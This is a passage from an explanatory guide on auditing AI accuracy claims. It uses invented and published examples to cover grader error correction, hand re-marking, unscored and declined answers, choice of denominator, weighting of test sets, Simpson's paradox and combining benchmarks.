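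A grader's error rates measured on one system may also be wrong for another. In one of Fiedler's tests, on biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but raw marks from an AI grader put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, because the grader was far better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's. The graders also did better on mathematics than on biology. So if the vendor measured its grader on invoices, or on last year's assistant, those error rates may not apply to handwritten forms or to the current product.

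Fiedler mostly advises evaluators to report how they got the score, including whether it is raw or corrected, the grader's sensitivity, specificity and J with their confidence intervals, the size and origin of the hand-marked sample, and which sources of chance the score's confidence interval covers. If J is low, Fiedler recommends weakening the claim rather than looking for the method that gives the best result.

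### Questions with several legitimate answers

Some questions have more than one acceptable answer, so their marking depends on how many the answer key allows. In one of the cybersecurity tests, the model must name the group that carried out an attack. APT28 and Fancy Bear are the same group, so a fair grader should accept either name. The benchmark's lenient scoring also gives credit for naming a related group, which raised Qwen3.6's score from 32 to 62 percent. A reader who sees only the 62 might think the model identified the attacker in most cases.

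Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, distinguishes between uncertainty that more information would remove and uncertainty that remains because the answer is a matter of judgement. For example, the end date of a contract may depend on whether the parties renewed it, which another document would settle. The testers can supply that document or accept "cannot tell from this document" as a correct answer. But competent lawyers may disagree about whether a clause is unusually strict, however many documents they read. For questions like that, the testers can list the acceptable answers in the key, or leave the questions out of the accuracy figure and report them separately. They should decide this before they see the assistant's responses, so that they aren't tempted to add whatever the assistant said to the list.

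People disagree even about fairly factual material. Two annotators who checked 50 of the disputed cybersecurity keys disagreed on 6 percent of them before discussing their verdicts. If careful markers disagree that often about a vendor's documents, the difference between 95 and 97 percent accuracy may mean little.

### Re-marking a sample by hand

The random audit of 100 answers described earlier is enough to reveal a problem with the marking. To measure the size of the problem, a reviewer should sample the accepted and rejected answers separately. The people re-marking them should work from the original documents, because anyone who only compares responses with the answer key will repeat its errors. They should not see the grader's verdicts. Ideally, two people mark each answer independently, using written rules, and then resolve any disagreements.

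The reviewer should spend most of the time on the accepted answers, because they make up 95 percent of the total in the example and any wrong ones among them are counted as correct in the vendor's headline figure. Suppose the reviewer draws 250 accepted and 50 rejected answers at random and gets the following invented results.

| Grader's mark | Answers | Re-marked | Found truly right | Estimate for all answers with this mark |
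|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | 1,805 | 250 | 239 | 1,726 |
| Wrong | 95 | 50 | 9 | 17 |
| **Total** | **1,900** | **300** | | **1,743** |

The estimated accuracy is 1,743 / 1,900, or 91.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 89 to 94 percent. The vendor's figure of 95.0 percent is outside that interval. The reviewer needs to scale up each group separately, as in the table, because rejected answers are heavily overrepresented in the sample. Adding 239 and 9 and dividing by 300 would give 82.7 percent, which is too low.

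This calculation doesn't require the grader's sensitivity or specificity, but it does require a hand-marked sample of the answers used to support the claim. Lee and colleagues show that the method becomes biased if the hand-marked answers come from a set with a different true accuracy. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works when the accuracies differ, provided the grader's error rates stay the same. The formula is therefore mainly useful when a vendor discloses its grader's error rates but not the answers.

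A reviewer who does have the answers may get a more precise estimate by hand-marking a random sample of them than by using the formula. By Lee and colleagues' calculation, correcting the example grader's marks would give an estimate with about 1.6 times the variance of one from hand-marking the same number of random answers. They compared seven AI graders on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of responses, and none was good enough to beat human marking alone, though one was on an easier benchmark.

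If the sample shows that the key or the grader is at fault, the vendor should fix it and re-mark all 1,900 stored responses. Vendors have much more reason to recheck the 95 failures than the 1,805 successes, but re-marking the failures alone can only raise the score. In the invented sample, it would add about 17 right answers and raise the claimed accuracy to 95.9 percent, while leaving about 79 wrong answers counted as correct.

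## Counting the answers that were left out

Re-marking can correct the marks on 1,900 answers, but the other 100 documents in the example claim have no mark, and the vendor left them out of the denominator. Dividing the same 1,805 correct answers by all 2,000 attempted documents gives 90.25 percent, nearly five points below the vendor's headline figure.

### How answers leave the count

Answers can go missing at any stage of a test, and often nobody decides to leave them out. The usual routes are these:

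- The system refuses, perhaps because a safety filter stopped the request, and the testers' software files the refusal as an error.
- The system replies "I don't know" or "I can't read this". The grader puts the reply in a category of its own, and the testers calculate accuracy over the rest.
- The system runs past a time limit. The software stops it and stores no response, so the grader has nothing to mark.
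- The system or the testing software crashes and leaves a blank in the results file. Many spreadsheet and statistics functions skip blanks when they take an average.
- The system answers, but the grading program can't find an answer in the text and records nothing.
- The testers decide that an item is broken and remove it, before or after seeing how the system did on it.
- Something fails and nobody records it. A script might skip files in an unusual format, or retry a failed request and save only the attempt that worked.

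Unrecorded failures are the hardest for a reviewer to find because they appear in no table. The best check is probably to compare the number of files in the original test set, rows in the item-level record, and requests on the hosting company's bill.

### Two readable answers out of a thousand

The clearest published case comes from the cybersecurity audit described in the previous section. In one task from the benchmark CTI-Bench, a model reads a description of a software flaw and gives the standard catalogue code for that type of flaw. Gemma-4 received 1,000 descriptions, and the grading program found a code in only two of its responses, both correct. CTI-Bench's scoring method divides the number of correct answers by the number of readable ones, so Gemma-4 scored 100 percent, compared with 0.2 percent over all 1,000 items. Most of the other responses contained text but no code, and in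 at least one the model had kept repeating the same number.

Gemma-4 ranked first among the ten models that Berriche and colleagues tested when scored by the benchmark's own method, and the runner-up scored 78.0 percent. Gemma-4 scored 70.9 percent once the auditors had standardised the prompts and the marking, so neither of its other two scores is a good measure of what it knows about software flaws. But the 0.2 percent does accurately reflect how many usable answers that test produced.

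Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. The audit lists 19 combinations of model and task in which accuracy differed by more than 5 points between the two denominators, and in ten of them the gap was over 40 points. The list includes all eight of the audit's open models but not GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, presumably because those two nearly always kept to the requested format. Leaving out unreadable answers therefore raises accuracy most for the models that produce the most of them.

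A second benchmark, AthenaBench, asks models to rate how severe a vulnerability is and scores them by how close they come to the official rating. It also drops unreadable ratings, which affected nine of the ten models. The auditors recalculated the scores for the worst case, counting each unreadable rating as the largest possible error, and the nine scores fell by a median of 55.9 points and by as much as 85.4.

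Testers can also make the opposite mistake and count questions the system never had a chance to answer. GPT-5.4's score of 0.3 percent on SecEval, mentioned in the previous section, is an example, because the model's host had rejected all 2,189 requests. Qwen3.6 scored 0.0 percent on RedSage-Bench because the software cut off every response at the first line break, before the model reached its answer. Without the cut-off, it scored 85.9 percent.

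Dividing by everything attempted is not always the honest choice, so a reviewer needs to know why each answer is missing. Until the vendor explains, the reviewer can only work out how much the missing answers could change the accuracy figure.

### Best and worst cases

Write c for the number of correct answers, v for the number scored and n for the number attempted. If every unscored response had been wrong, accuracy over all attempted items would be c/n. If every one had been right, it would be (c + n − v)/n. The true figure has to lie between the two:

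c/n ≤ accuracy over all attempted items ≤ (c + n − v)/n.

For the example claim, the worst case is 1,805 / 2,000, or 90.25 percent, and the best case is 1,905 / 2,000, or 95.25 percent. The gap between them always equals the unscored share of the attempted items, here 5 percent. The vendor's 95.0 percent is close to the top of this range, and would be right for all 2,000 documents only if the assistant would have read 95 of the 100 missing ones correctly.

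That is hard to believe once the missing documents are broken down by type.

| Document type | Attempted | Unscored | Share unscored | Accuracy on scored | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Invoices | 1,600 | 40 | 2.5% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 98.1% |
| Contracts | 300 | 30 | 10.0% | 84.1% | 75.7% | 85.7% |
| Handwritten forms | 80 | 24 | 30.0% | 71.4% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Foreign-language papers | 20 | 6 | 30.0% | 64.3% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
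| **Total** | **2,000** | **100** | **5.0%** | **95.0%** | **90.25%** | **95.25%** |

The share of documents left unscored, because the assistant gave no answer that could be marked, ranges from 2.5 percent for invoices to 30 percent for handwritten forms, which the assistant also reads least accurately. Handwritten forms are 4 percent of the attempted documents but 24 percent of the unscored ones. The omissions are clearly not random, since the assistant tends to give no markable answer on the same kinds of document it tends to misread.

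A more realistic estimate assumes that the assistant would have read the missing documents as accurately as the scored documents of the same type. It would then have got about 85 of the 100 right, and its accuracy over all 2,000 documents would be 94.5 percent. Even this may be too high, because within each type the missing documents could be the faintest scans or the longest contracts. A reviewer who has the documents can check by reading the 100 missing ones, which should take a few hours at most.

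Two other problems can lower the range. The calculation assumes the grader's marks are correct. With the re-marked estimate of 1,743 right answers from the previous section, the range would be about 87 to 92 percent. The calculation also excludes any documents the vendor removed before the first run. If the vendor had set aside another 50 as illegible, the worst case would be 1,805 / 2,050, or 88.0 percent.

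### How medical researchers handle unclear results

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for much longer, because a scan can be too blurred to read and a blood test can give a borderline value. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) reviews 110 articles on how to analyse such cases. Following earlier work, it distinguishes between missing results (nothing was recorded), uninterpretable results (the test took place but its result is invalid) and intermediate results (between clearly positive and clearly negative). The document assistant could produce all three, by crashing, returning garbled text, or reporting that a digit is either a 1 or a 7.

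Leaving out intermediate results tends to overstate a test's accuracy, because the excluded patients are often those whose disease is only partly developed. The remaining patients are mostly clear cases, so the test looks better than it would in a clinic. Under the STARD guideline, a set of reporting rules for studies of diagnostic accuracy, researchers should therefore report missing and inconclusive results and explain how they handled them. These rules are worth copying in AI testing, though many medical researchers don't follow them. Stahlmann and colleagues cite a finding that 40 percent of studies of one type of heart scan excluded such results, and another that only a third of the diagnostic studies examined had reported them adequately.

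One method in the review is a table with six cells instead of the usual four, which counts positive, negative and inconclusive results separately for patients with and without the disease. Another is the test yield, the share of tests that give a usable result. If missing results are counted as wrong, accuracy over all attempts is the yield multiplied by the accuracy on the usable results. For the example claim, this is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Because both factors are 95 percent, a reader who saw only one could easily mistake it for the product.

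The strictest medical rule, called "intention to diagnose", counts every inconclusive result against the test, as a negative if the patient has the disease and as a positive if not. This is the same calculation as the worst case above. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a guide to sources of bias, recommends it as a precaution against overstated accuracy. Stahlmann and colleagues report that it can also produce substantially biased estimates, since a repeated or completed test would have been right for some of those patients. The 90.25 percent is therefore best read as a lower bound. A reviewer who quoted it as the assistant's accuracy would also be making a strong assumption, that every answer left out should count as wrong.

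Some evaluations of AI in medicine already follow these rules. In *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*, ChatGPT had to classify 300 growths on or near the ovaries, 155 malignant and 145 benign. The paper reports a main analysis that counts inconclusive responses as misclassifications and a second that excludes them. The researchers did the same for cases where the Simple Rules, a rival set of criteria, did not apply. A software vendor could do this by adding one line to its results table.

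Stahlmann and colleagues stress that nobody can deduce from the data alone why some of it is missing. The vendor's 95.0 rests on the assumption that the missing documents are like all the others, and the 94.5 on the assumption that they are like others of their type. The reviewer can't tell from the scored answers which is closer to the truth, and so has to ask for the logs.

### Declining to answer as a third outcome

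The logs might show that the assistant said it could not read many of the missing documents. In an accounts department, a clerk would handle a document that the assistant had declined, whereas a misread amount could go straight into a payment. Neither denominator reflects this difference, because dividing by 2,000 counts a declined document as an error and dividing by 1,900 leaves it out.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models from that year on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The test's grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*). The last row of the table below is calculated from the others.

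| Outcome | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right, as a share of questions answered | 46% | 24% |

Accuracy over all questions puts o4-mini slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If only the questions each model answered are counted, gpt-5-thinking-mini is far ahead, but it declined to answer more than half the test.

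The choice between gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right answer does. Suppose a right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses p points. Over 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26p and o4-mini scores 24 − 75p. The scores are equal when p is 2/49, or about 0.04. If a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good, gpt-5-thinking-mini is the better model despite its lower accuracy. OpenAI had some interest in making this argument, since its newer model declined more often, but that does not affect the arithmetic.

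Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests reward guessing. A guess has some chance of earning a point and "I don't know" has none, so developers who train their models to do well on tests end up with models that guess. They want the scoring of existing tests to change, because they don't think separate tests for false statements would help much while the best-known leaderboards still rank models by accuracy. OpenAI suggests penalising confident errors more heavily than expressions of uncertainty, as some school exams have long done with negative marking.

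Dropping declined questions from the denominator rewards an assistant for declining. An assistant that read only the ten clearest invoices in a pile of 2,000 and declined the rest could score 100 percent. Publishing the share of items answered next to the error rate on those answers addresses this problem, and *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports its results this way. Buyers can then judge for themselves whether a low share answered is a problem. A buyer with plenty of clerks to handle the declined invoices may prefer a cautious assistant.

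Testers sometimes count declining to answer as a right answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines accuracy as a correct answer or a correct abstention, and reports 96 to 98 percent for its best method on a 50-item test. The definition makes sense when the material doesn't contain the answer, as with an invoice that has no due date. But the percentage then includes questions the program didn't answer. In another of the paper's tests, all 100 questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them, so a program that declined everything would have scored 100 percent. The paper presents its results on that test only as a measure of abstention. A vendor could count correct abstentions toward "95 percent accurate" without disclosing it, so a reviewer should ask how many there are.

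### Scoring part of a benchmark

Developers also leave out items that their own equipment can't run. Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified needs a working copy of an old version of some software project, which is awkward to set up. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports a score of 54.6 percent for the model, omitting 23 problems that would not run on the company's infrastructure. It also reports that the score would be 52.1 percent if those problems counted as failures, and it names all 23 in a footnote.

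A later launch page, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), gives a score of 74.9 percent and names the same 23 omitted problems, but has no figure for the full 500. The formula above puts that figure between about 71 and 76 percent. Two days earlier, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) had announced 74.5 percent on all 500 problems and noted that OpenAI's scores covered only 477. Since 74.5 is inside GPT-5's range, readers can't tell from the two headline scores which model solved more of the benchmark. Comparisons within OpenAI's own table are sounder, because it leaves out the same problems for every model.

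Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on which the research group explains its own testing, gives an example in which omitting tasks barely changed a score. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks, for reasons such as tests that need network access, and describes such exclusions as fairly common among developers. Anthropic used only 489 tasks for an earlier model. In theory, dropping 16 tasks could move a score by 3.2 points. To estimate the actual effect, Epoch AI took the results of a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, from a public leaderboard that runs all 500 tasks. Removing the 16 changed its score from 59.9 to 59.8 percent. Models had also solved 11 of the 16 at least once in the leaderboard's runs, so the excluded tasks were not especially hard.

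OpenAI's 23 problems are a different set, but omitting them probably made little difference either. OpenAI dropped the benchmark in February 2026, but the episode is still a useful precedent because the evidence that the omissions were harmless came from other people's results on a public benchmark. In the example, nobody outside the vendor has tested any system on the 100 missing documents, and their distribution across document types suggests that they are harder than average.

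### When it is fair to leave an answer out

In their own scoring, Berriche and colleagues excluded a question from both the numerator and the denominator if the AI grader failed, for example by returning nothing. If the model being tested returned something empty or unreadable, they kept the question and counted it as wrong.

The testers should write such a rule down before they see any results. Otherwise they may look for defective documents only among the assistant's failures, which can only raise the score. They should also apply the rule to every system in the comparison, removing a document for all the assistants if they remove it for one, so that every assistant takes the same test. Testers can exclude broken items, such as a contract with its last page missing, on the same terms. The worst case means little for those items because nobody could have answered them.

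It isn't always clear whether the prompt or the model is to blame for a failure. The prompt for CyberMetric, another of the audited benchmarks, ends with an instruction to reply in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Foundation-Sec, a small cybersecurity model, returned nothing on 490 of the 500 questions and scored 1.0 percent. Three other models also failed badly, while six did well with the same wording. After the auditors removed the placeholder and standardised the rest of the test, Foundation-Sec scored 85.2 percent. They class this as a defect in the prompt, but a buyer whose staff write clumsy prompts might reasonably see it as a weakness in the model. The best course is to fix the prompt, run every model again and publish both sets of scores.

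Timeouts raise the same question. A timeout is a failure of the assistant if customers would not wait longer than the time limit, but not if the hosting company had an outage. After an outage, the testers can run the affected documents again, just as medical researchers can usually repeat a test when the reason for an unclear result plainly has nothing to do with the disease. The vendor should then rerun every affected document, whether or not it expects a good result, and state how many there were.

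Berriche and colleagues want every benchmark to report how it sets the denominator and what share of responses are invalid. A reviewer checking a vendor's claim should ask for both denominators and the number of documents left unscored for each reason. As a hypothetical example, suppose the vendor's logs listed the following reasons for the 100 unscored documents.

| Reason for the missing mark | Documents | Treatment |
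|---|---:|---|
| Assistant said it could not read the document | 31 | Stays in, as declined |
| Assistant crashed or ran out of time | 29 | Stays in, as a failure |
| Assistant's output was unreadable | 22 | Stays in, as a failure |
| Grader returned no verdict | 18 | Leaves the count |
| **Total** | **100** | |

Excluding the 18 grader faults leaves 1,982 documents. The assistant read 91.1 percent of them correctly and 4.8 percent wrongly, and gave no usable answer on the other 4.1 percent. The vendor can print these figures beside its 95.0 percent of 1,900 so that buyers can see where the difference comes from. It can also remove this last exclusion by having someone mark the assistant's 18 responses by hand, since they are still on file and marking them would take an hour or so.

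## Combining test sets of unequal size and difficulty

Counting the missing documents lowered the vendor's figure by about five points. Combining the four document types differently can lower it by another 20 points or more. Invoices supply 1,560 of the 1,900 scored answers, and the assistant reads them far better than the other three types, so the 95.0 percent mostly reflects its accuracy on invoices.

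### Three averages of the same four scores

Write aᵢ for the accuracy on test set i, nᵢ for the number of answers counted in it, N for the total counted and k for the number of test sets. Pooled accuracy is then an average in which each test set counts in proportion to its size:

pooled accuracy = (n₁/N)a₁ + (n₂/N)a₂ + … + (nₖ/N)aₖ

The average of test-set scores gives every set the same weight:

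average of test-set scores = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ) / k

A buyer can also choose weights w₁ to wₖ, adding up to 1, that match the documents it expects to process:

average weighted by expected use = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

The table combines the four accuracies from the previous section (98.0, 84.1, 71.4 and 64.3 percent of scored answers) in each of the three ways. The last row is for an invented property company whose mail is 40 percent invoices, 40 percent contracts, 15 percent handwritten forms and 5 percent foreign-language papers. The last column includes all attempted documents and counts the unscored ones as wrong.

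| Method | Weight on invoices | Scored answers | All attempted documents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pooled accuracy | 82% (80% of attempted) | 95.0% | 90.25% |
| Average of test-set scores | 25% | 79.5% | 66.6% |
| Weighted by expected use | 40% | 86.8% | 78.2% |

Pooled accuracy is the share of the vendor's test documents that the assistant got right. If the vendor drew those documents at random from a stream of mail like the buyer's, this is the figure the buyer needs. The mix of document types is then informative too, and counting every document once makes good use of the data. But a vendor may have tested 1,600 invoices and 20 foreign-language papers only because invoices were easy to get, in which case a buyer has no reason to weight the results that way.

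The equal average instead measures how well the assistant does on a document type picked at random from the four. It suits a buyer who doesn't yet know which documents they'll receive, or who needs the product to handle every type. A major advantage is that the vendor can't raise it just by testing more invoices. But a quarter of the result depends on 14 foreign-language papers, so one more correct paper would raise the average by 1.8 points, while one more correct invoice would raise it by less than 0.02.

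The equal average also depends on how the vendor divides the test sets. If it split the invoices into emailed, scanned and photographed ones, and the assistant read 98.0 percent of each correctly, there would be six test sets and the equal average would rise from 79.5 to 85.6 percent, even though the assistant's answers would be the same.

Weighting by expected use comes closest to what a buyer wants to know, and a buyer can get the weights by sorting a month of its own mail. The property company would do best to set the weights before it sees the scores, since it could otherwise justify almost any figure between 64.3 and 98.0. It also has to assume that its contracts are about as hard to read as the vendor's. If the company isn't sure of its workload, it can instead calculate what mix would make the headline figure true. Invoices would have to make up at least 78 percent of the mail for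 accuracy on scored answers to reach 95 percent, even if the rest were all contracts.

Published benchmarks differ in size even more than the vendor's test sets. The eight cybersecurity benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited range from 100 questions (MMLU-CS) to 30,000 (RedSage-Bench). Pooling all their questions would give RedSage-Bench 62 percent of the weight and MMLU-CS 0.2 percent. Over 95 percent of RedSage-Bench's questions test knowledge recall, so the pooled score would mostly measure what a model remembers about security rather than how well it analyses an attack. Averaging the eight benchmark scores equally would solve that problem, but one MMLU-CS question would then count as much as 300 from RedSage-Bench.

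### When the combining rule picks the winner

The choice of average matters even more when a buyer compares two products. Suppose a rival assistant read the same scored documents and got 96 percent of the invoices right, along with 90 percent of the contracts, 80 percent of the handwritten forms and 75 percent of the foreign-language papers. Its pooled accuracy would be 94.5 percent, behind the vendor's 95.0. But its equal average would be 85.3 percent, ahead of the vendor's 79.5, and for the property company it would score 90.2 percent to the vendor's 86.8. The vendor's assistant is better only on invoices, but its pooled accuracy is higher because invoices carry so much weight in the pooled figure.

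In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) tested a language model built for the Italian market and combined its results dataset by dataset, using either scores or ranks. The model beat three popular international models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12b and Ministral-3-8B, on two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. It did worse than all three on a test of Italian, a test of using software tools and a test of very long inputs. Three of the nine datasets are mathematics tests and only one was written in Italian, so an equal average of the datasets favours mathematics. An Italian law firm should weight them differently. Averaging ranks would not help the firm much, because ranks treat a lead of half a point the same as a lead of 40 points.

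In these comparisons each product is better at something, so it is reasonable for the winner to depend on the weights. Pooling can also put a system ahead that is worse at everything. In this invented comparison, systems X and Y each answered 1,000 items:

| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| System X | 196 of 200 (98.0%) | 640 of 800 (80.0%) | 836 of 1,000 (83.6%) |
| System Y | 768 of 800 (96.0%) | 150 of 200 (75.0%) | 918 of 1,000 (91.8%) |

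X is more accurate than Y on both easy and hard items, yet Y leads by more than eight points overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It happens because X was tested mostly on hard items and Y mostly on easy ones, so the two totals weight easy and hard items differently. X comes out ahead whenever both are tested on the same mix. If half the items had been easy and half hard, for example, X would have scored 89.0 percent and Y 85.5.

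The standard real example comes from a 1986 comparison of kidney stone treatments. Open surgery succeeded more often than a less invasive operation on both small stones (93 versus 87 percent) and large stones (73 versus 69 percent). It succeeded less often over all patients (78 versus 83 percent) because the surgeons had used it mainly on large stones.

The reversal can't happen if both systems answered exactly the same items and the testers counted every answer, because each document type then has the same weight for both systems. It can happen when a vendor compares its own score with one that a rival published for a different collection of documents, or when a vendor compares two versions of one product. If the vendor adds more handwritten forms to this year's tests, an assistant that has improved on every document type may appear to have got worse. The reversal can also happen on a shared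 test set if one system declines the hard items and is scored on an easier mix. A reviewer should therefore compare the systems within each document type first, and then apply one set of weights to both.

### How uneven scores are within real benchmarks

The document types in the example claim are labelled, but a published benchmark may contain just as much variety without labels. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) examined 19 benchmarks using 36 open models from five families (Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-3 and OLMo 2). They used a program to sort each benchmark's questions into groups that a model treated alike, based on the probabilities the model gave to possible words in the answer, and then measured the model's accuracy in each group.

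They summarise the result in an index called Harmony. For a group with share wᵢ of the questions and accuracy aᵢ, in a benchmark where the model's overall accuracy is μ, they calculate

pᵢ ∝ wᵢ · exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²),

where b reflects the typical spread between groups and the pᵢ add up to 1. A group therefore gets a small p if it has few questions or if its accuracy is far from the overall score. Harmony is the entropy of these values, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, divided by log k so that it runs from 0 to 1. It is 1 when all groups are the same size and the model's accuracy in each is equally close to its overall score, and it approaches 0 when a single group accounts for nearly everything.

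To test whether low Harmony matters, Uzunoğlu and colleagues made benchmarks more balanced by removing questions that closely resembled others, then recalculated the scores. Accuracy barely changed on benchmarks with high Harmony, such as the reading test BoolQ, but on those with low Harmony, such as the medical test PubMedQA, it often changed by more than chance would explain. They had removed more questions from the low-Harmony benchmarks, which could have caused the difference, but the pattern held when they removed the same share from every benchmark. Some benchmark scores therefore depend heavily on how many questions of each kind the builders included. The rebalanced score isn't necessarily the correct one, since a balanced mix may be no closer to the questions anyone uses the AI for.

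The example claim has a Harmony of about 0.24 when the four document types are used as the groups. The index also falls when groups differ in size, so even an assistant that read all four types equally well would get only 0.42 on the same documents. The index is useful for screening many benchmarks at once, but a reviewer who already has the four percentages learns more from those.

The breakdowns in *The Flaw of Averages* show why. On a set of college physics questions, Qwen3-4B, a small model, scored 58.8 percent overall, but it got every question on solid-state physics right and only 11.8 percent of those in a group labelled "Physics Phenomena and Application". The larger Qwen3-14B scored 69.6 percent overall but did worse than the smaller model on special relativity (57.1 percent against 71.4) and electromagnetism (66.7 percent against 83.3). Some of these gaps rest on very few questions.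 Electromagnetism makes up 5.9 percent of the set, or six questions, so Qwen3-14B was behind by one answer. On college biology, where Harmony was higher, the models ranked in almost the same order in every group as they did overall. All the models are much weaker than today's leading systems, which may have different gaps. Splitting the scores by subject still takes little work, but readers need the number of questions in each part to judge the results.

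### Reporting the spread

Medical researchers face this problem whenever several trials of one drug give different results. They calculate a result for each trial and then combine the results, a procedure called meta-analysis. They don't usually pool the patients as if they had all been in one trial, partly because of Simpson's paradox.

If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the usual tool is a random-effects model. It assumes that each trial has its own true result, because the patients, doses and hospitals differ, and that these true results are scattered around a centre. The researchers estimate the centre, M, and the standard deviation of the true results around it, written τ. They can then report a confidence interval for the centre and also a wider range, called a prediction interval, for the true result in the next similar trial. An approximate formula for the prediction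 interval is

M ± t · √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of M and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of trials. More trials shrink SE, but they don't shrink τ, because a real difference between hospitals stays the same however many patients take part.

Suppose the vendor had tested its AI assistant on contracts from twelve law firms. The average accuracy is 84 percent with a standard error of 1.3 points, and τ is 4 points. The confidence interval for the average is about 81 to 87 percent. The prediction interval for a thirteenth firm, which vendors have little reason to advertise, is about 75 to 93 percent. A law firm considering the assistant is the thirteenth firm, so it should plan around the wider range.

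The method works poorly on the four document types in the example claim. After allowing for chance within each test set, τ is about 13 points. A prediction interval for a fifth document type, calculated on log odds to keep it between 0 and 100 percent, runs from under 1 percent to over 99. That width is reasonable, because four widely scattered results are almost no help in predicting a fifth. The model also requires document types to be draws from a common population, and there is no good reason to treat them that way. Law firms come much closer to meeting that requirement. When the reason for a difference is as plain as it is here, the vendor should publish the four scores with their counts and keep prediction intervals for variation it can't explain, such as the variation between customers.

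### Many tests, little independent evidence

Even a long list of test sets can measure largely the same thing. The cybersecurity audit covered 23 tasks, including recalling facts, rating how severe a vulnerability is and naming the group behind an attack. Berriche and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on ten models' scores across all 23, which finds the weighted combination of tasks along which the models differ most. This combination explained 95.25 percent of the variance in the standardised scores. If every pair of tasks were equally correlated, that would correspond to a correlation of about 0.95. A model that did well on one task nearly always did well on the rest, so the other 22 added little information about which models were stronger in general.

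The ten models ranged from GPT-5.4 to models small enough to run on a single computer, and such large differences in general ability make finer ones look small. A single component would probably explain less of the variation among ten models of similar strength. The analysis also doesn't measure how hard the tasks are, only how models differ. If every assistant read invoices much better than handwriting, and the best at one were the best at the other, a single component would explain nearly all the variation between models, but a buyer with handwritten forms would still need to know the score on handwriting.

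The rankings were also less stable than the 95.25 percent suggests. Two of the benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, each have one task on rating the severity of vulnerabilities and another on identifying attackers. Berriche and colleagues compared how each pair of tasks ranked the models, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.29 for rating severity and 0.24 for identifying attackers. Ignoring ties, that means the tasks in each pair put fewer than two-thirds of all pairs of models in the same order, compared with half expected by chance. The differences in ranking coincide with differences in how the two benchmarks extract and mark answers. So 23 tasks can provide little independent evidence about general strength and still give conflicting results about which of two particular models is better.

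Overlap also distorts averages, because closely related tests each count in full. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) proposes giving a benchmark less weight when the collection contains others like it. A program compares the benchmarks' written descriptions and divides each benchmark's weight by the amount of similar material in the collection. Two benchmarks with identical descriptions get half the usual weight each, and a benchmark unlike any other keeps nearly all of its weight. Lin and Lin tested this on 5,371 developer-published scores for 354 model configurations, adding four copies of existing benchmarks. The copies moved models by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking with equal weights, compared with 0.63 places with the reduced weights.

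The reduced weights did not make the ranking more accurate. When Lin and Lin tested how well each method predicted the models' order on held-back benchmarks, the two kinds of weighting did about equally well. The method therefore protects against deliberate or accidental padding but does little else. It can also distort results when developers report different tests. If two near-identical benchmarks each get half weight and a developer has published a score on only one, that subject counts half as much in its model's result as in that of a rival with both scores. Calculating the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks it has scores on, fixes this.

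A reviewer of the example claim can do something similar by eye. If 400 of the vendor's invoices come from one supplier and use one template, they are closer to a single test repeated 400 times than to 400 separate tests. The reviewer should check how the accuracy changes when that supplier is given less weight.

### One scale for systems that took different tests

The comparisons so far have assumed that both systems have a score on every test set, but real tables of results are mostly empty. In Lin and Lin's collection of 148 benchmarks, only 10.3 percent of the cells contain a score. Averaging whatever scores each model has would risk Simpson's paradox, because a model with results only on easy tests would rank first.

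School examiners have a way round this, called item response theory, for comparing pupils who sat different papers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the idea to whole benchmarks. They give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, on the same scale, along with a slope α:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

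A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The score rises towards 100 as capability increases and falls towards 0 as it decreases. The slope determines how quickly the score changes with capability.

A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. This works because the tests have models in common. If models A and B both took test 2, their scores on it show which is stronger. If A also took test 1 and B also took test 3, the program can compare the difficulty of tests 1 and 3, although no model took both. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

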